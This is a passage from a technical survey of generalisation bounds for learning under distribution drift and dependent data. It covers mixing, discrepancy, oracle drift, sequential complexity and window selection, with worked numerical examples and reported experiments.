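$$\min_{h\in H}R_t(h) \;+\; \frac2n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=0}^{ik-1}\Delta_{t-j} \;+\; c\sqrt{\frac dn} \;+\; n\,\beta(k).$$

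- **Best risk.** The first term is the lowest marginal risk in the class at step $t$, so the other three bound the excess risk.
- **Drift.** The $i$-th kept example is $ik$ steps old, and the inner sum limits how far the distribution has moved since then. The factor of 2 has the same origin as in the earlier bound on the excess risk. For a constant drift rate the term is $(n+1)k\Delta$, or roughly $m\Delta$. Thinning hardly affects it, because the kept examples cover the same stretch of time.
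- **Statistical error.** Only the $n$ kept examples count. The constant $c$ is at least 1, and the proof does not specify it.
- **Mixing penalty.** The last term is the cost of treating the kept examples and the test example as independent. A wider gap reduces it twice over, because $\beta(k)$ falls and there are fewer examples to replace.

With a window of 2,000 examples and a gap of 20, the learner keeps 100 examples. If $d = 10$, $c = 1$ and $\beta(k) = 0.7^k$, the statistical term rises from $\sqrt{10/2000} = 0.07$ to $\sqrt{10/100} = 0.32$, and the penalty is $100 \times 0.7^{20}$, or about 0.08. The table shows the effect of other gaps.

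| Gap $k$ | Examples kept | Statistical term | Mixing penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.22 | 5.65 | 5.87 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 80 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 50 | 0.45 | 0.00003 | 0.45 |

At the running example's drift rate, the drift term adds about 0.20 to every row. It is safer to overestimate the gap, because a gap that is slightly too short makes the bound vacuous, while one that is too long loosens it only a little.

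Since $d/n$ is about $dk/m$, thinning affects the statistical term as if the VC dimension were $k$ times larger. The best window and the error therefore both grow by a factor of $k^{1/3}$. In the running example, a gap of 24 increases the best window from 630 examples to about 1,800, and the error from 0.19 to about 0.56, including the penalty.

### The cumulative rate

Hanneke and Yang then add up these bounds over the stream. They assume that the drift rates $\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_T$ add up to at most the order of $T^\alpha$ for some $\alpha < 1$, and that $\beta(k)$ falls at least as fast as $k^{-r}$. With a window and a gap that both grow over time, the cumulative excess risk is at most of order

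$$T^{\frac{3+(2+\alpha)r}{3+3r}}.$$

The exponent is below 1, so the average excess risk per prediction tends to zero. As mixing becomes faster, $r$ grows and the exponent approaches $(2+\alpha)/3$. The cube-root rate for independent examples gives the same exponent if the drift rate falls like $t^{\alpha-1}$.

For $\alpha = 0.5$, the exponent is 0.92 when $r = 1$ and 0.83 in the limit. With unit constants, the average excess risk after a million predictions is then 0.32 and 0.10 respectively. The learner needs to know $\alpha$ and $r$ but not the individual drift rates. However, the guarantee is asymptotic and can be uninformative even after a million steps. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, the prescribed window at that point is 317 examples and the gap is 32, so the learner trains on nine examples. For a class with $d = 10$, the statistical term is then greater than 1.

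Hanneke and Yang leave open whether their rate is optimal. If the marginal distributions never change, their technique gives a better rate, of order $T^{(3+r)/(3+2r)}$, because the learner can use the whole history with wider gaps. For $r = 1$ the exponent is 0.80, compared with 0.83 from the general theorem with $\alpha = 0$.

### What thinning wastes

Discarding 19 examples out of 20 simplifies the proof but loses the information they carry. In *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition*, Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2019) show that a class of VC dimension $d$ is learnable to within $\varepsilon$ from about $d/\varepsilon^2$ dependent examples, as in the independent case, up to logarithmic factors. The examples must all have the same marginal distribution and satisfy Dobrushin's condition, which requires the influences on any one example to add up to less than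 1. The influence of example $j$ on example $i$ is the most that changing $j$ alone can alter the distribution of $i$ when all the others are fixed.

Dagan and colleagues compare this approach with a blocking bound by Mohri and Rostamizadeh on a sequence whose dependence $\beta(k)$ falls no faster than about $1/k$. Blocking needs about $n = d/\varepsilon^2$ nearly independent examples and a penalty $n\beta(k)$ below $\delta$. The gap $k$ between them must then be about $n/\delta$, so the total is about $n^2/\delta = d^2/(\delta\varepsilon^4)$ examples. For $d = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 20 million, with unit constants and no logarithms. Dagan and colleagues' bound for the same sequence requires about 1,300 examples, but relies on a somewhat stronger condition than Dobrushin's.

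The comparison does not carry over directly to drifting streams, because Dagan and colleagues assume identical marginal distributions. But it shows that a large mixing penalty can come from the proof method rather than from uninformative data.

### A bound without mixing

Mixing is hard to verify from data, and learning does not always require it. If a single coin toss determines a whole stream, the stream never mixes, but a learner can predict it perfectly after one example. Kuznetsov and Mohri can avoid assuming mixing because they bound the risk given the history rather than the marginal risk.

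For a fixed predictor, the difference between each loss and its expected value given the past has conditional mean zero, however strongly the examples depend on one another. A weighted sum of these differences concentrates almost as well as a sum of independent terms, so no thinning is necessary and the bound uses the full effective sample size.

What remains is the gap between the past conditional risks and the next one. Kuznetsov and Mohri measure it by a *conditional discrepancy*,

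$$\mathrm{disc}(w) = \sup_{h\in H}\Big(R_{T+1}(h\mid\text{history}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,R_t(h\mid\text{history before } t)\Big).$$

For losses between 0 and 1, fixed weights and a chosen scale $a > 0$, every $h$ in $H$ then satisfies

$$R_{T+1}(h\mid\text{history}) \le \hat R_w(h) + \mathrm{disc}(w) + 2a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_a/\delta)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $N_a$ is a covering number adapted to dependent data.

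On the coin stream, the conditional risks of the predictors "always 1" and "always 0" stay constant after the first step. With equal weights, the conditional discrepancy is therefore only $0.5/T$, although $\beta(k)$ is 0.5 for every $k$.

Weights help much more in the weather example than under steady drift, because an example's relevance depends on the state it followed and not on its age. The weather's marginal distribution never changes, so there is no drift in the ordinary sense. But if today is rainy, "always dry" will be wrong tomorrow with probability 0.9, whereas its past conditional risks average about 0.5, so the conditional discrepancy under equal weights is about 0.4. If the learner gives weight only to days that followed a rainy day, the discrepancy is zero, and about 500 of 1,000 examples still count. Kuznetsov and Mohri make the same point with a random walk on a ring of states.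 Because such weights depend on the data, Kuznetsov and Mohri also extend the bound to hold for all weights at once.

For independent examples, the conditional discrepancy reduces to the weighted form of the drift term derived earlier. It is not guaranteed to be small, and the learner cannot compute it directly because it includes the unknown next-step risk.

### Why complexity depends on the dependence

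The covering number in this bound differs from the ordinary one because dependence complicates symmetrisation. When examples are independent, swapping one with its ghost doesn't affect the others. On a dependent stream, a swap at step 3 changes the history before step 4, and therefore the distribution of example 4. The proof has to consider both swapping and not swapping at every step, which produces a binary tree of examples in which each path from the root is one possible sequence of swaps.

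A *sequential cover* is a set of trees of numbers that contains, for every predictor and every path, a tree whose values along that path are close to the predictor's losses. The *sequential covering number* is the size of the smallest such set. *Sequential Rademacher complexity* measures how well the class of predictors can fit random signs when each input may depend on the earlier signs.

The corresponding version of the VC dimension is the *Littlestone dimension*. It is the depth of the deepest tree of inputs such that, for every way of labelling the inputs along a path, some predictor in the class gives exactly those labels. Unlike the inputs in a shattered set, which are fixed in advance, each input in the tree may depend on the earlier labels.

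Thresholds on a line have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension. To see why the latter is infinite, suppose an adversary chooses inputs between 0 and 1, starting with 0.5. If the label is positive, the cut-off must lie at or below 0.5, so the next input is 0.25; if it is negative, the next input is 0.75. The adversary can keep halving the interval forever, and some threshold will always fit every label so far. If the adversary picks the labels by tossing a fair coin, any learner makes 500 mistakes on average in 1,000 rounds, while the best threshold in hindsight makes none.

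Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2018), in *Online Learning*, show that the right complexity measure depends on how the inputs are chosen. If the inputs are i.i.d., classical Rademacher complexity determines the achievable regret up to a constant, even if an adversary chooses the labels. If an adversary also chooses the inputs, sequential Rademacher complexity determines the achievable regret up to a logarithmic factor.

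The adversary's strategy requires unlimited precision, since the remaining interval is only $2^{-1000}$ wide after 1,000 rounds. Rakhlin and colleagues therefore add uniform noise of width $\gamma$ to each input. This makes thresholds learnable again, with regret at most of order $\sqrt{T\ln(T/\gamma)}$. Making the noise a million times narrower adds only about 14 to the logarithm.

Most real streams are neither i.i.d. nor adversarial, so Kuznetsov and Mohri average the sequential covering number over trees generated by the stream's distribution. In their example, every input is 0 or 1 and repeats the previous one with probability 2/3. Thresholds between 0 and 1 can behave in only two ways on this stream, so the expected covering number is 2. For $T = 1{,}000$, equal weights and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term of the bound is 0.09, with a negligible contribution from the scale $a$. Using the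 largest covering number over all trees, which is at least $2^T$, would make this term greater than 1 for every $T$.

The expected covering number depends on the unknown distribution, however, and the bounds that avoid it can be extremely loose. For linear and kernel regression, Kuznetsov and Mohri replace it with sequential Rademacher complexity, which gives a complexity term of order $(\ln T)^2/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$. This shows how the error scales, but the bound is too large to be useful as a number. In their theorem for squared error, the factor in front of $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$ is about 145,000 at $T = 1{,}000$ when inputs, coefficient vectors and prediction errors have size at most 1.

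### Fast rates for weighted, dependent data

In *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, Brock and Nagler return to mixing but avoid much of the penalty from blocking. They separate the *learning error* from the drift. The learning error is how far the learned predictor is from the best predictor of any kind for the weighted past, and the drift is how far that best predictor is from the best one for the next step. The theorem bounds only the learning error, which combines statistical and approximation error.

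The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. A predictor's excess risk is at most a constant times its squared distance from the best predictor.
2. If two predictors are close under one of the stream's distributions, they are about equally close under all the others.
3. Predictors that are close on average are also close at every single input, up to a factor $1/C$. The theorem also allows $C = 0$, which makes this assumption empty, but the improved rate requires $C > 0$.
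4. The Bernstein condition holds in its strongest form under the weighted mixture of past distributions. Squared error satisfies it automatically.
5. The loss and the predictors are bounded, and a small change in a prediction changes the loss only a little.

For linear regression, the second and third assumptions hold if no combination of the features stays close to zero. The theorem also measures complexity by covering numbers, where the distance between two predictors is their largest difference at any input. Any two different thresholds disagree completely at some input, so the class of thresholds has an infinite covering number at small scales. The same is true of the linear classifier in the running example, so the theorem is useful for predictors with real-valued outputs but not for that classifier under the zero-one loss.

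Brock and Nagler measure dependence in two ways. Besides $\beta(k)$, they use $\rho(k)$, the largest correlation between any function of one example and any function of the example $k$ steps later. The sum

$$K = 1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\rho(k)$$

limits how much dependence can inflate the variance of an average. If $\rho(k) = 0.7^k$, then $K$ is about 5.7, and 2,000 equally weighted examples are worth about 350 for this purpose. Thinning with a gap of 20 left only 100.

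For a linear model with $p$ features, the squared learning error is, without constants and logarithms, at most

$$\frac{Kp}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \left(\frac{b\,p}{C\,n_{\text{eff}}}\right)^2.$$

The block length $b$ is the shortest for which $(T/b)\,\beta(b) \le \delta$, so that the proof can treat alternate blocks as independent.

### All weights at once

The bound holds simultaneously for every weight vector in a chosen family, with total failure probability at most $2\delta$. This matters because learners usually choose their weights by testing several on past data. A bound for one fixed weight vector does not cover weights chosen this way, for the same reason that a bound for one fixed predictor does not cover a predictor selected from many.

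Allowing a choice of weight vectors adds the logarithm of the number of essentially different vectors to the complexity. With 10,000 past examples, there are at most 10,000 uniform windows ending at the present, which add about 9, roughly as much as one more model parameter. Exponential forgetting also adds only a logarithm, although its forgetting factor can take infinitely many values. The family of all possible weight vectors is too large for the explicit rates to apply.

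### How the proof avoids the loss of rate

Suppose $\beta(k)$ falls only polynomially, like $k^{-2.5}$. For a million examples and a fixed $\delta$, the block length is about 52 with unit constants. Earlier proofs in effect count each block as one example, so the million are worth only about 19,000, and the squared error is of order $T^{-0.71}$ instead of $1/T$.

Brock and Nagler use Bernstein's inequality, which separates the variance of a sum from the largest value any of its terms can take. The largest possible sum over a block grows with the block length $b$, but the variance depends on $K$, which does not grow with $b$.

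Their proof then sorts predictors into shells by excess risk. In the shell where the learning error is about $r$, predictors are within about $r$ of each other on average. By the third assumption, they differ by at most about $r/C$ at any input. The largest sum over a block is therefore about $br/C$, which shrinks as the learner gets closer to the best predictor. Solving the resulting inequality for $r^2$ puts the block length into the squared second term above. With a million examples, $C = 1$ and one parameter, that term is about $3\times10^{-9}$, compared with $K\times10^{-6}$ for the first, so all the examples count, apart from the factor $K$.

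This works whenever $\beta(k)$ falls faster than $1/k$ and $K$ is finite. Brock and Nagler note that it improves on earlier results even with equal weights and no drift. The loss of rate remains if $C = 0$. For neural networks, they set $C = 0$ and assume exponentially fast mixing, which keeps the blocks short.

### The lower bound

To check whether the factor $K$ is necessary, Brock and Nagler consider estimating a mean with $d$ coordinates. They divide the stream into several segments of equal length, each with its own mean. Within a segment, every group of $g$ consecutive observations shares the same random error, so a segment of 1,000 observations with $g = 5$ contains only 200 independent ones.

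If the estimates must be good for all $J$ segments at once, no method can guarantee an expected largest squared error below the order of $(d+\ln J)$ divided by the number of independent observations per segment. For $d = 10$ and $J = 10$, this is about 0.06 with unit constants. The term $\ln J$ comes from covering $J$ weight vectors simultaneously. In this construction $K = 2g-1 = 9$, so the factor in the upper bound is within a factor of two of the true loss. The lower bound does not test the term with the block length, and it covers only one form of dependence in one estimation problem.

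### The numerical illustration

Brock and Nagler also compute the errors for a forecasting task, in which a weighted average of past values predicts the next mean of a noisy series. The noise is $+0.35$ or $-0.35$ and keeps its sign for blocks of random length, usually 5 steps but occasionally far longer. The dependence between noise values fades only polynomially over time. Without drift, the squared error still falls like $1/T$, as it does for independent noise, but their formulas imply that it is about seven times larger, so 2,048 observations are worth about 300 independent ones.

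They then add drift in two ways. In one series of 2,048 observations, the mean jumps from $-0.05$ to $0.05$ when 256 observations remain. The best uniform window is about 300 observations, slightly longer than the time since the jump, because including a few old observations reduces the noise more than it biases the average. In the other series, the mean rises steadily by a total of 0.5 and the learner uses exponential forgetting. The best weights fall by a factor of $e$ about every 150 steps, compared with about every 80 steps for independent noise of the same size. Dependence therefore increases both the error and the best memory length. Each example is worth less, so the learner does better by accepting more drift to collect enough of them.

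## Measuring the drift term

The bounds so far measure drift by the discrepancy between past distributions and the next one. Other measures can be far larger or smaller on the same stream. The right measure depends on whether the bound limits the risk or the excess risk, because some changes raise every predictor's risk without changing which predictor is best.

### Four measures, from coarsest to finest

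Total variation distance ignores the loss and the hypothesis class, so it can be large even when drift is harmless. In an example from Mohri and Muñoz Medina, inputs are drawn uniformly from a tall rectangle, which then slides down until it barely overlaps its old position. If the rectangle is 100 units high and the overlap is 2 units high, the total variation distance is 0.98. But if every predictor is a threshold on the horizontal coordinate, and one of these thresholds determines the labels, the slide changes no predictor's risk, so the discrepancy is 0.

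The maximum in the discrepancy includes predictors so poor that no sensible learner would choose them. A *localised discrepancy* restricts the maximum to predictors whose average past risk is within some $\varepsilon$ of the lowest in the class. It still counts changes that affect all these predictors equally.

In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Brock and Nagler measure only how far the best choice for the past falls short now. Let $\bar h$ be the predictor in $H$ with the lowest average past risk, and $h^*$ the one with the lowest risk at the next step. The *oracle drift* is

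$$R_{T+1}(\bar h) - R_{T+1}(h^*).$$

An oracle is a predictor that one could pick only by knowing the true distributions. A learner with unlimited data from the past distributions would choose $\bar h$, so the oracle drift is the excess risk that this learner would still have. It does not measure how hard the current problem is; for example, if every predictor's risk rises by 0.3, the oracle drift is 0.

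For the zero-one loss, the measures are ordered as follows, provided that $\varepsilon$ is large enough for the localised maximum to include $h^*$:

$$\tfrac12\,\text{oracle drift} \;\le\; \text{localised discrepancy} \;\le\; \text{discrepancy} \;\le\; \text{total variation distance}.$$

The table gives their values in two cases: the earlier drug example with thresholds, and a rise in label noise from 5% to 15%.

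| Measure | Takes no account of | Doses change | Labels get noisier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | the loss and the class | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Discrepancy | how good each predictor is | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Localised discrepancy | whether the best predictor changes | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Oracle drift | the level of risk | 0.20 | 0 |

In the drug example, the old best threshold now has a risk of 0.6 and the new best has a risk of 0.4, so the oracle drift is 0.2. Localising does not help here, because the old best threshold is also the predictor whose risk changed most.

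### Noisier labels

Symmetric label noise flips every label with the same probability, whatever the input. Suppose this probability rises from 5% to 15%, and one classifier in the class always gives the correct label, meaning the label before any flip. A classifier that disagrees with it on a share $V$ of inputs then has a risk of

$$0.05 + 0.9V \ \text{ before the change and } \ 0.15 + 0.7V \ \text{ after it.}$$

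The best classifier has $V = 0$, so its risk rises by 0.10. No other classifier's risk changes by more, so the discrepancy is 0.10. A learner that measured an error rate of 5% on the old data and predicted the same rate for the next step would be wrong by 0.10, which is why a bound on the risk must include the discrepancy.

The ranking of the classifiers has not changed, since a larger $V$ means a higher risk both before and after the drift, so the old data can still be used to find the best classifier. They are slightly better than new data for this purpose. A classifier with $V = 0.1$ makes 9 more errors than the best one per 100 old examples, but only 7 more per 100 new ones, so fewer old examples are needed to detect the difference. A bound on the excess risk therefore need not include a drift term here. The discrepancy bound derived earlier does include one, doubled to 0.20, and a learner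 that chose its window by that bound would discard useful data.

Whether the best predictor changes also depends on the loss. Suppose the predictor outputs the probability of label 1 and the loss is squared error. At an input whose correct label is 1, the best forecast falls from 0.95 to 0.85, so the old forecast now has an excess risk of $0.1^2 = 0.01$.

### Oracle drift in linear regression

Brock and Nagler split the gap between the learned predictor $\hat h$ and the best predictor of any kind into three parts:

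$$\underbrace{R_{T+1}(\hat h)-R_{T+1}(\bar h)}_{\text{statistical error}} + \underbrace{R_{T+1}(\bar h)-R_{T+1}(h^*)}_{\text{oracle drift}} + \underbrace{R_{T+1}(h^*)-R_{\min}}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

In their earlier work on fast rates, they tracked the best predictor of any kind, which can be awkward to analyse. For example, if the inputs lie on the left in one period and on the right in a later one, and the slope differs between the two, a straight line is best for each period but a bent line is best for the combined past.

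They then work out the oracle drift for linear regression. The response is $y = \beta_t^{\top}x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma_t^2$, the predictor has $p$ coefficients, and the loss is squared error. The risk of a coefficient vector $\beta$ is

$$R_t(\beta) = \sigma_t^2 + (\beta-\beta_t)^{\top}G_t\,(\beta-\beta_t),$$

where the matrix $G_t$ holds the average products of the features. This function is a bowl with its lowest point at $\beta_t$. A bowl is nearly flat at the bottom, so a small step away from it raises the risk only by an amount proportional to the square of the step. If $\bar\beta$ is the best coefficient vector for the past, the oracle drift is exactly $(\bar\beta-\beta_{T+1})^{\top}G_{T+1}(\bar\beta-\beta_{T+1})$.

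Discrepancy is the largest difference between the old and new risks over the whole class, including predictors far from the optimum. For example, suppose we predict a mean with a constant between $-1$ and $1$ under squared loss. If the mean moves from 0 to 0.1, the oracle drift is 0.01. The discrepancy is 0.21, because the squared distance from the constant $-1$ to the mean rises from 1 to 1.21. Halving the movement divides the oracle drift by four but the discrepancy only by about two.

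For linear regression in general, Brock and Nagler show that the discrepancy is of the same order as the sum of the change in the mean square of the response, the change in $G$, and the slope of the current risk at $\bar\beta$. Of these, only the slope affects the oracle drift, which is proportional to the slope's square. Two kinds of drift leave the slope, and therefore the oracle drift, at zero.

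- **Noise drift.** Only the noise variance changes, so the bowl moves up or down and keeps its shape. The discrepancy equals the gap between the average past variance and the current one. Localising cannot reduce it, because every predictor's risk changes by the same amount. Subtracting the lowest risk from each bowl before comparing them removes it completely.
- **Feature drift.** Only the distribution of the features changes, so the bowl gets steeper or shallower around the same lowest point. Suppose there is one feature with a true coefficient of 0.5, the class allows coefficients from $-1$ to $1$, and the feature's mean square rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The discrepancy is then 0.45. Localising with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ reduces it to 0.01. Subtracting the lowest risks does not help, because the shape has changed.

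In both cases a learner can train on all $n$ past examples and have an excess risk of order $p/n$, up to logarithmic factors, as with i.i.d. data. This assumes that dependence between examples fades exponentially. A guarantee based on discrepancy has an extra term that need not shrink as $n$ grows. The result for feature drift also requires the linear model to be correct, since such drift can otherwise move the best-fitting line.

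For other classes with adjustable parameters, Brock and Nagler prove that the squared distance between $\bar h$ and $h^*$ is at most a constant times the squared difference between the gradients of the past and current risks at $\bar h$. The proof requires the current risk to curve upwards between $\bar h$ and $h^*$, which it may not do under the zero-one loss. For example, if inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the labels have no noise, a threshold that is off by 0.01 has an excess risk of 0.01 rather than its square, 0.0001. The quadratic result therefore does not contradict the earlier lower bounds for classification.

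### The simulations

Brock and Nagler illustrate these results with simulated series of about 200 steps. They compute most of the errors exactly from the known distributions, so the simulations show the size of the effects but do not test the theory on real data.

In the first series the mean stays at 0 while the noise variance rises from 0.12 to 2.72. The learner uses exponential weights with an average age of about 23 steps. The formulas give a discrepancy of 0.52 by the end, while the oracle drift is 0 throughout.

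In the second series, the mean climbs from $-0.85$ to $0.80$ with an added seasonal wave. With a much longer memory, the oracle drift at the last step is 0.32 and the discrepancy is 4.95. The discrepancy is large partly because the class includes every constant from $-4$ to $4$, and the maximum occurs at $-4$.

This series also shows that using too much or too little past data increases the error. Weighting all past observations equally gives an expected squared error of 0.69 at the last step, almost all of it from drift. Using only the latest observation gives 0.40, almost all from noise. The best exponential weights have an effective sample size of about 14 and give an error of 0.05.

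The last simulation fits a step function with $q$ equal bins to a curve that changes over time. More bins lower the approximation error and raise the statistical error, as usual, but they also raise the oracle drift. The oracle drift is 0.015 with a single bin, which averages away most of the change in the curve, and approaches 0.14 as the bins become narrow.

### Why quadratic drift allows a longer window

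If the coefficients move by $s$ per step and constants are set to 1, the oracle-drift bound for a window of $m$ examples is $p/m + (ms)^2$, and the discrepancy bound is $p/m + ms$. The first is smallest at $m = (p/(2s^2))^{1/3}$ and the second at $m = \sqrt{p/s}$. The table shows the results for $p = 10$.

| Drift $s$ per step | Best window and error, quadratic | Best window and error, first-order |
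|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 171 examples, 0.09 | 100 examples, 0.20 |
| 0.0001 | 794 examples, 0.02 | 316 examples, 0.06 |

At $s = 0.001$, a learner that follows the discrepancy bound trains on 100 examples, for which the quadratic formula gives 0.11. Its error is therefore lower than the discrepancy bound suggests, but the learner could have reduced it further by using 71 more examples.

The quadratic bound improves on the first-order bound by a larger factor as the drift slows, because its best value is of order $(ps)^{2/3}$ rather than $\sqrt{ps}$. The difference is larger still if the coefficients wander, so that their distance from the current ones grows only with the square root of the elapsed time. In that case, for $s = 0.001$, the quadratic bound gives a best window of about 3,160 examples with an error of 0.006, whereas the first-order bound gives about 740 examples with an error of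 0.04.

When $ms$ exceeds 1, the squared term is larger. Both bounds limit the same oracle drift, so Brock and Nagler use whichever is smaller.

### Why one example per distribution is not enough

All of these measures compare unknown distributions, and a stream may contain only one example from each, which is too little to estimate drift without further assumptions. Suppose every label on one stream is a fresh fair coin toss, so the distribution never changes. On another stream, someone tossed a fair coin for every step in advance and fixed the labels accordingly. Each distribution on the second stream gives probability 1 to a single label, so for the predictors "always 0" and "always 1" the discrepancy between consecutive distributions is 1 about half the time. Any given sequence of labels is equally likely on both streams, so an estimator that correctly returns no drift on the first will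 also return none on the second.

An estimator has to pool examples, which is justified only if their distributions are the same or close. The next distribution is a further problem because the learner usually has no examples from it.

### Many labelled examples per period

*Theory and Algorithm for Batch Distribution Drift Problems* (Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri, 2023) studies streams that divide into known periods, such as months, with a fixed distribution within each period. The learner has many labelled examples from each past period and a moderate number from the current one, for instance from its first few days.

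The estimated discrepancy between two periods is the largest difference, over all predictors in the class, between a predictor's average losses in the two samples. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ examples, the estimate is typically within order $\sqrt{1/n_1+1/n_2}$ of the true discrepancy. If we set the constants to 1 and ignore the complexity of the class, the error is about 0.10 for 10,000 past examples and 100 current ones, nearly all of it due to the small current sample. For two past periods with 10,000 examples each, it is about 0.014.

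Awasthi and colleagues use the accurate comparisons to correct the inaccurate ones. By the triangle inequality, the discrepancies of two neighbouring periods from the current one differ by at most the discrepancy between those neighbours. The corrected estimates stay as close as possible to the original ones while satisfying these limits. This smooths erratic jumps, but it cannot remove an error shared by all the estimates, such as one caused by an unusual current sample.

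Some predictor's loss will always differ between two samples by chance, so the estimated discrepancy tends to be too high when there is little drift. If the current sample is large enough, the learner can train a reasonably accurate predictor on part of it and take the maximum only over similar predictors, which gives a localised discrepancy. The learner still needs a maximum, because adding a single predictor's estimated difference in loss to its loss on past data gives back its loss on the current sample, so the past data contribute nothing.

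If the periods are unknown, Awasthi and colleagues train a predictor on the current sample, compute its losses on the history and fit a step function to the losses. The jumps mark the boundaries between periods, and the differences in loss give lower bounds on the discrepancies.

The DRIFT algorithm adds the estimated discrepancy of each past example's period to the loss on that example. It then chooses the predictor and the example weights together, penalising uneven weights and the movement of weight away from the current sample. The experiments use a simplified version called SDRIFT.

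In one synthetic experiment, the learner had 120 examples from each of two past periods and 120 from the current one. The first past period had the same distribution as the current one. In the second, Awasthi and colleagues reversed the sign of a growing share of the responses. SDRIFT gave the second period less weight as this share grew. Even with every sign reversed, it did better than training on the current sample alone, because it could still use the first period. But Awasthi and colleagues tuned SDRIFT on a validation set ten times the size of the current sample, and few learners in practice would have so many spare labelled examples.

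They also ran five regression tasks on real data. In one, the learner predicted December wind speeds at an Irish weather station from those at 11 other stations, with January to November as the past periods. The table gives the mean squared error of three methods as a multiple of the error from training on the current period alone.

| Task | Weights from unlabelled discrepancy | Exponential weights | SDRIFT |
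|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 1.12 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Airline | 1.78 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gas | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| News | 1.13 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Traffic | 2.20 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

SDRIFT had the lowest error on every regression task, but apart from the gas data it improved on training with the current sample alone by only 3% to 6%. On the airline data, a standard time-series model did almost as well, with a ratio of 0.945. On four classification tasks, SDRIFT was between 1% and 13% more accurate than training on the current period alone. It was the best method on three of them, and the time-series model was the best on the fourth, a room-occupancy task.

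### Unlabelled data and recent data

The method in the table's first column relies on a version of discrepancy that needs no labels. It measures how much the rate at which two predictors disagree changes between two distributions, and takes the largest change over all pairs of predictors in the class. Mohri and Muñoz Medina note that, for classes of limited complexity, $n$ inputs from each distribution are enough to estimate it to within order $1/\sqrt n$. A spam filter, for example, could collect thousands of unlabelled messages in a day, and the distribution hardly changes in that time.

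If the same predictor in the class gives the correct labels before and after the change, the unlabelled discrepancy is at least as large as the labelled one and so can safely replace it in a bound. But the unlabelled discrepancy cannot detect changes in the labels. It is 0 in the label-noise example, and would still be 0 if every label were reversed. Awasthi and colleagues add a correction for differences in the labels, but a learner without current labels must assume this correction is small. In the experiments, the unlabelled method also gave every past period the same total weight, which may explain part of its large errors.

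A third option is to treat the most recent window of the stream as a stand-in for the future. Kuznetsov and Mohri can estimate their conditional discrepancy under additional assumptions, and Brock and Nagler describe the main one as requiring that a recent window be close to the future. The learner then compares older data with the recent window, but cannot observe the gap between that window and the next step.

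Choosing the length of the stretch involves the same trade-off as choosing the training window. With unit constants, a stretch of $r$ examples has a sampling error of $\sqrt{d/r}$ and may be $r\Delta/2$ away from the next distribution. In the running example, the sum of these two terms is smallest, at 0.15, when $r = 1{,}000$. But the average discrepancy over the best training window of 630 examples is at most about 0.03, so the estimate would be too inaccurate to detect the drift that matters. Methods that adapt the window avoid estimating the drift separately.

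Oracle drift is no easier to estimate, because it depends on the best current predictor, which the learner is trying to find. Brock and Nagler leave methods that adapt to it for future research.

### When a change in loss means a change of model

In practice, many learners monitor only the current model's average loss, measured on each new example before training on it. They treat a rise in this loss as showing that the model is out of date. Hinder and colleagues examine when this inference is right.

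Let $h_1$ be the best predictor in the class for an earlier period, and let $R_1^*$ and $R_2^*$ be the lowest risks in the class in the earlier and later periods. Since $R_1(h_1) = R_1^*$,

$$R_2(h_1)-R_1(h_1) = \underbrace{R_2(h_1)-R_2^*}_{\text{oracle drift}} + \underbrace{R_2^*-R_1^*}_{\text{change in difficulty}}.$$

In the drug example with thresholds, the rise of 0.6 consists of an oracle drift of 0.2 and an increase in difficulty of 0.4. Hinder and colleagues prove results that follow the same logic. If the lowest risk does not fall, a predictor's loss must rise when it stops being the best. If the lowest risk does not rise, any rise in loss means that the predictor is no longer the best. If the lowest risk stays constant, the loss rises exactly when the predictor stops being the best. They also prove this last result for models trained on large samples, provided that the training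 method approaches the best predictor in the class.

When the lowest achievable risk changes, monitoring the loss can trigger retraining that cannot help or miss a change that makes retraining worthwhile. A rise in label noise from 5% to 15% increases the loss by 0.10, but retraining cannot undo the increase. Suppose instead that the noise falls from 15% to 5% while the correct label changes on one ninth of the inputs. The old classifier's risk was 0.15 and is now $0.05 + 0.9/9 = 0.15$. The monitored loss does not change, although a new classifier could have a risk of 0.05.

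A more direct test is to train a second model on recent data and compare it with the first on the same fresh examples, so that the change in difficulty cancels out. Hinder and colleagues formalise this comparison but note that training a new model for every possible window is usually impractical.

They also distinguish two ways in which a model can become outdated. *Strong* model drift means that no single predictor is close to the best in both periods. *Weak* model drift means only that some predictor that was the best no longer is. The change of doses causes strong drift for thresholds but only weak drift for intervals. Every interval that starts at 30 milligrams and ends at 60 or more made no errors on the old doses. At the new doses, the interval from 30 to 70 still makes none, but the one from 30 to 100 is wrong for 60% of patients. The old data are consistent with the interval from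 30 to 70 but do not determine where the interval should end, so the learner should keep them and add new data.

In their example of strong drift under a fixed labelling rule, each data point has two features, and its label is positive when both have the same sign. If the first feature is always negative early in the stream and always positive later, a linear classifier has to reverse its decision boundary.

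Hinder and colleagues created controlled drift in eight synthetic and three real datasets. They produced real drift by switching labels and virtual drift by dividing the input space with a random decision tree. They tested eight types of model, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. Both kinds of drift significantly reduced accuracy for every model and dataset, except that the effect of virtual drift was inconclusive for the perceptron and the linear support vector machine on one synthetic dataset.

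They also trained models on old and new data combined. These models were less accurate than models trained without drift when the drift was real, but there was mostly no clear difference when it was virtual. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods gained most from the additional data, while naive Bayes, the perceptron and the linear support vector machine did not benefit. So if a flexible model becomes less accurate after virtual drift, that is a reason to collect more data rather than discard the old data. Because switching labels does not make them noisier, the experiments did not test the false alarms that noisier labels can cause.

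## Choosing the window when the drift rate is unknown

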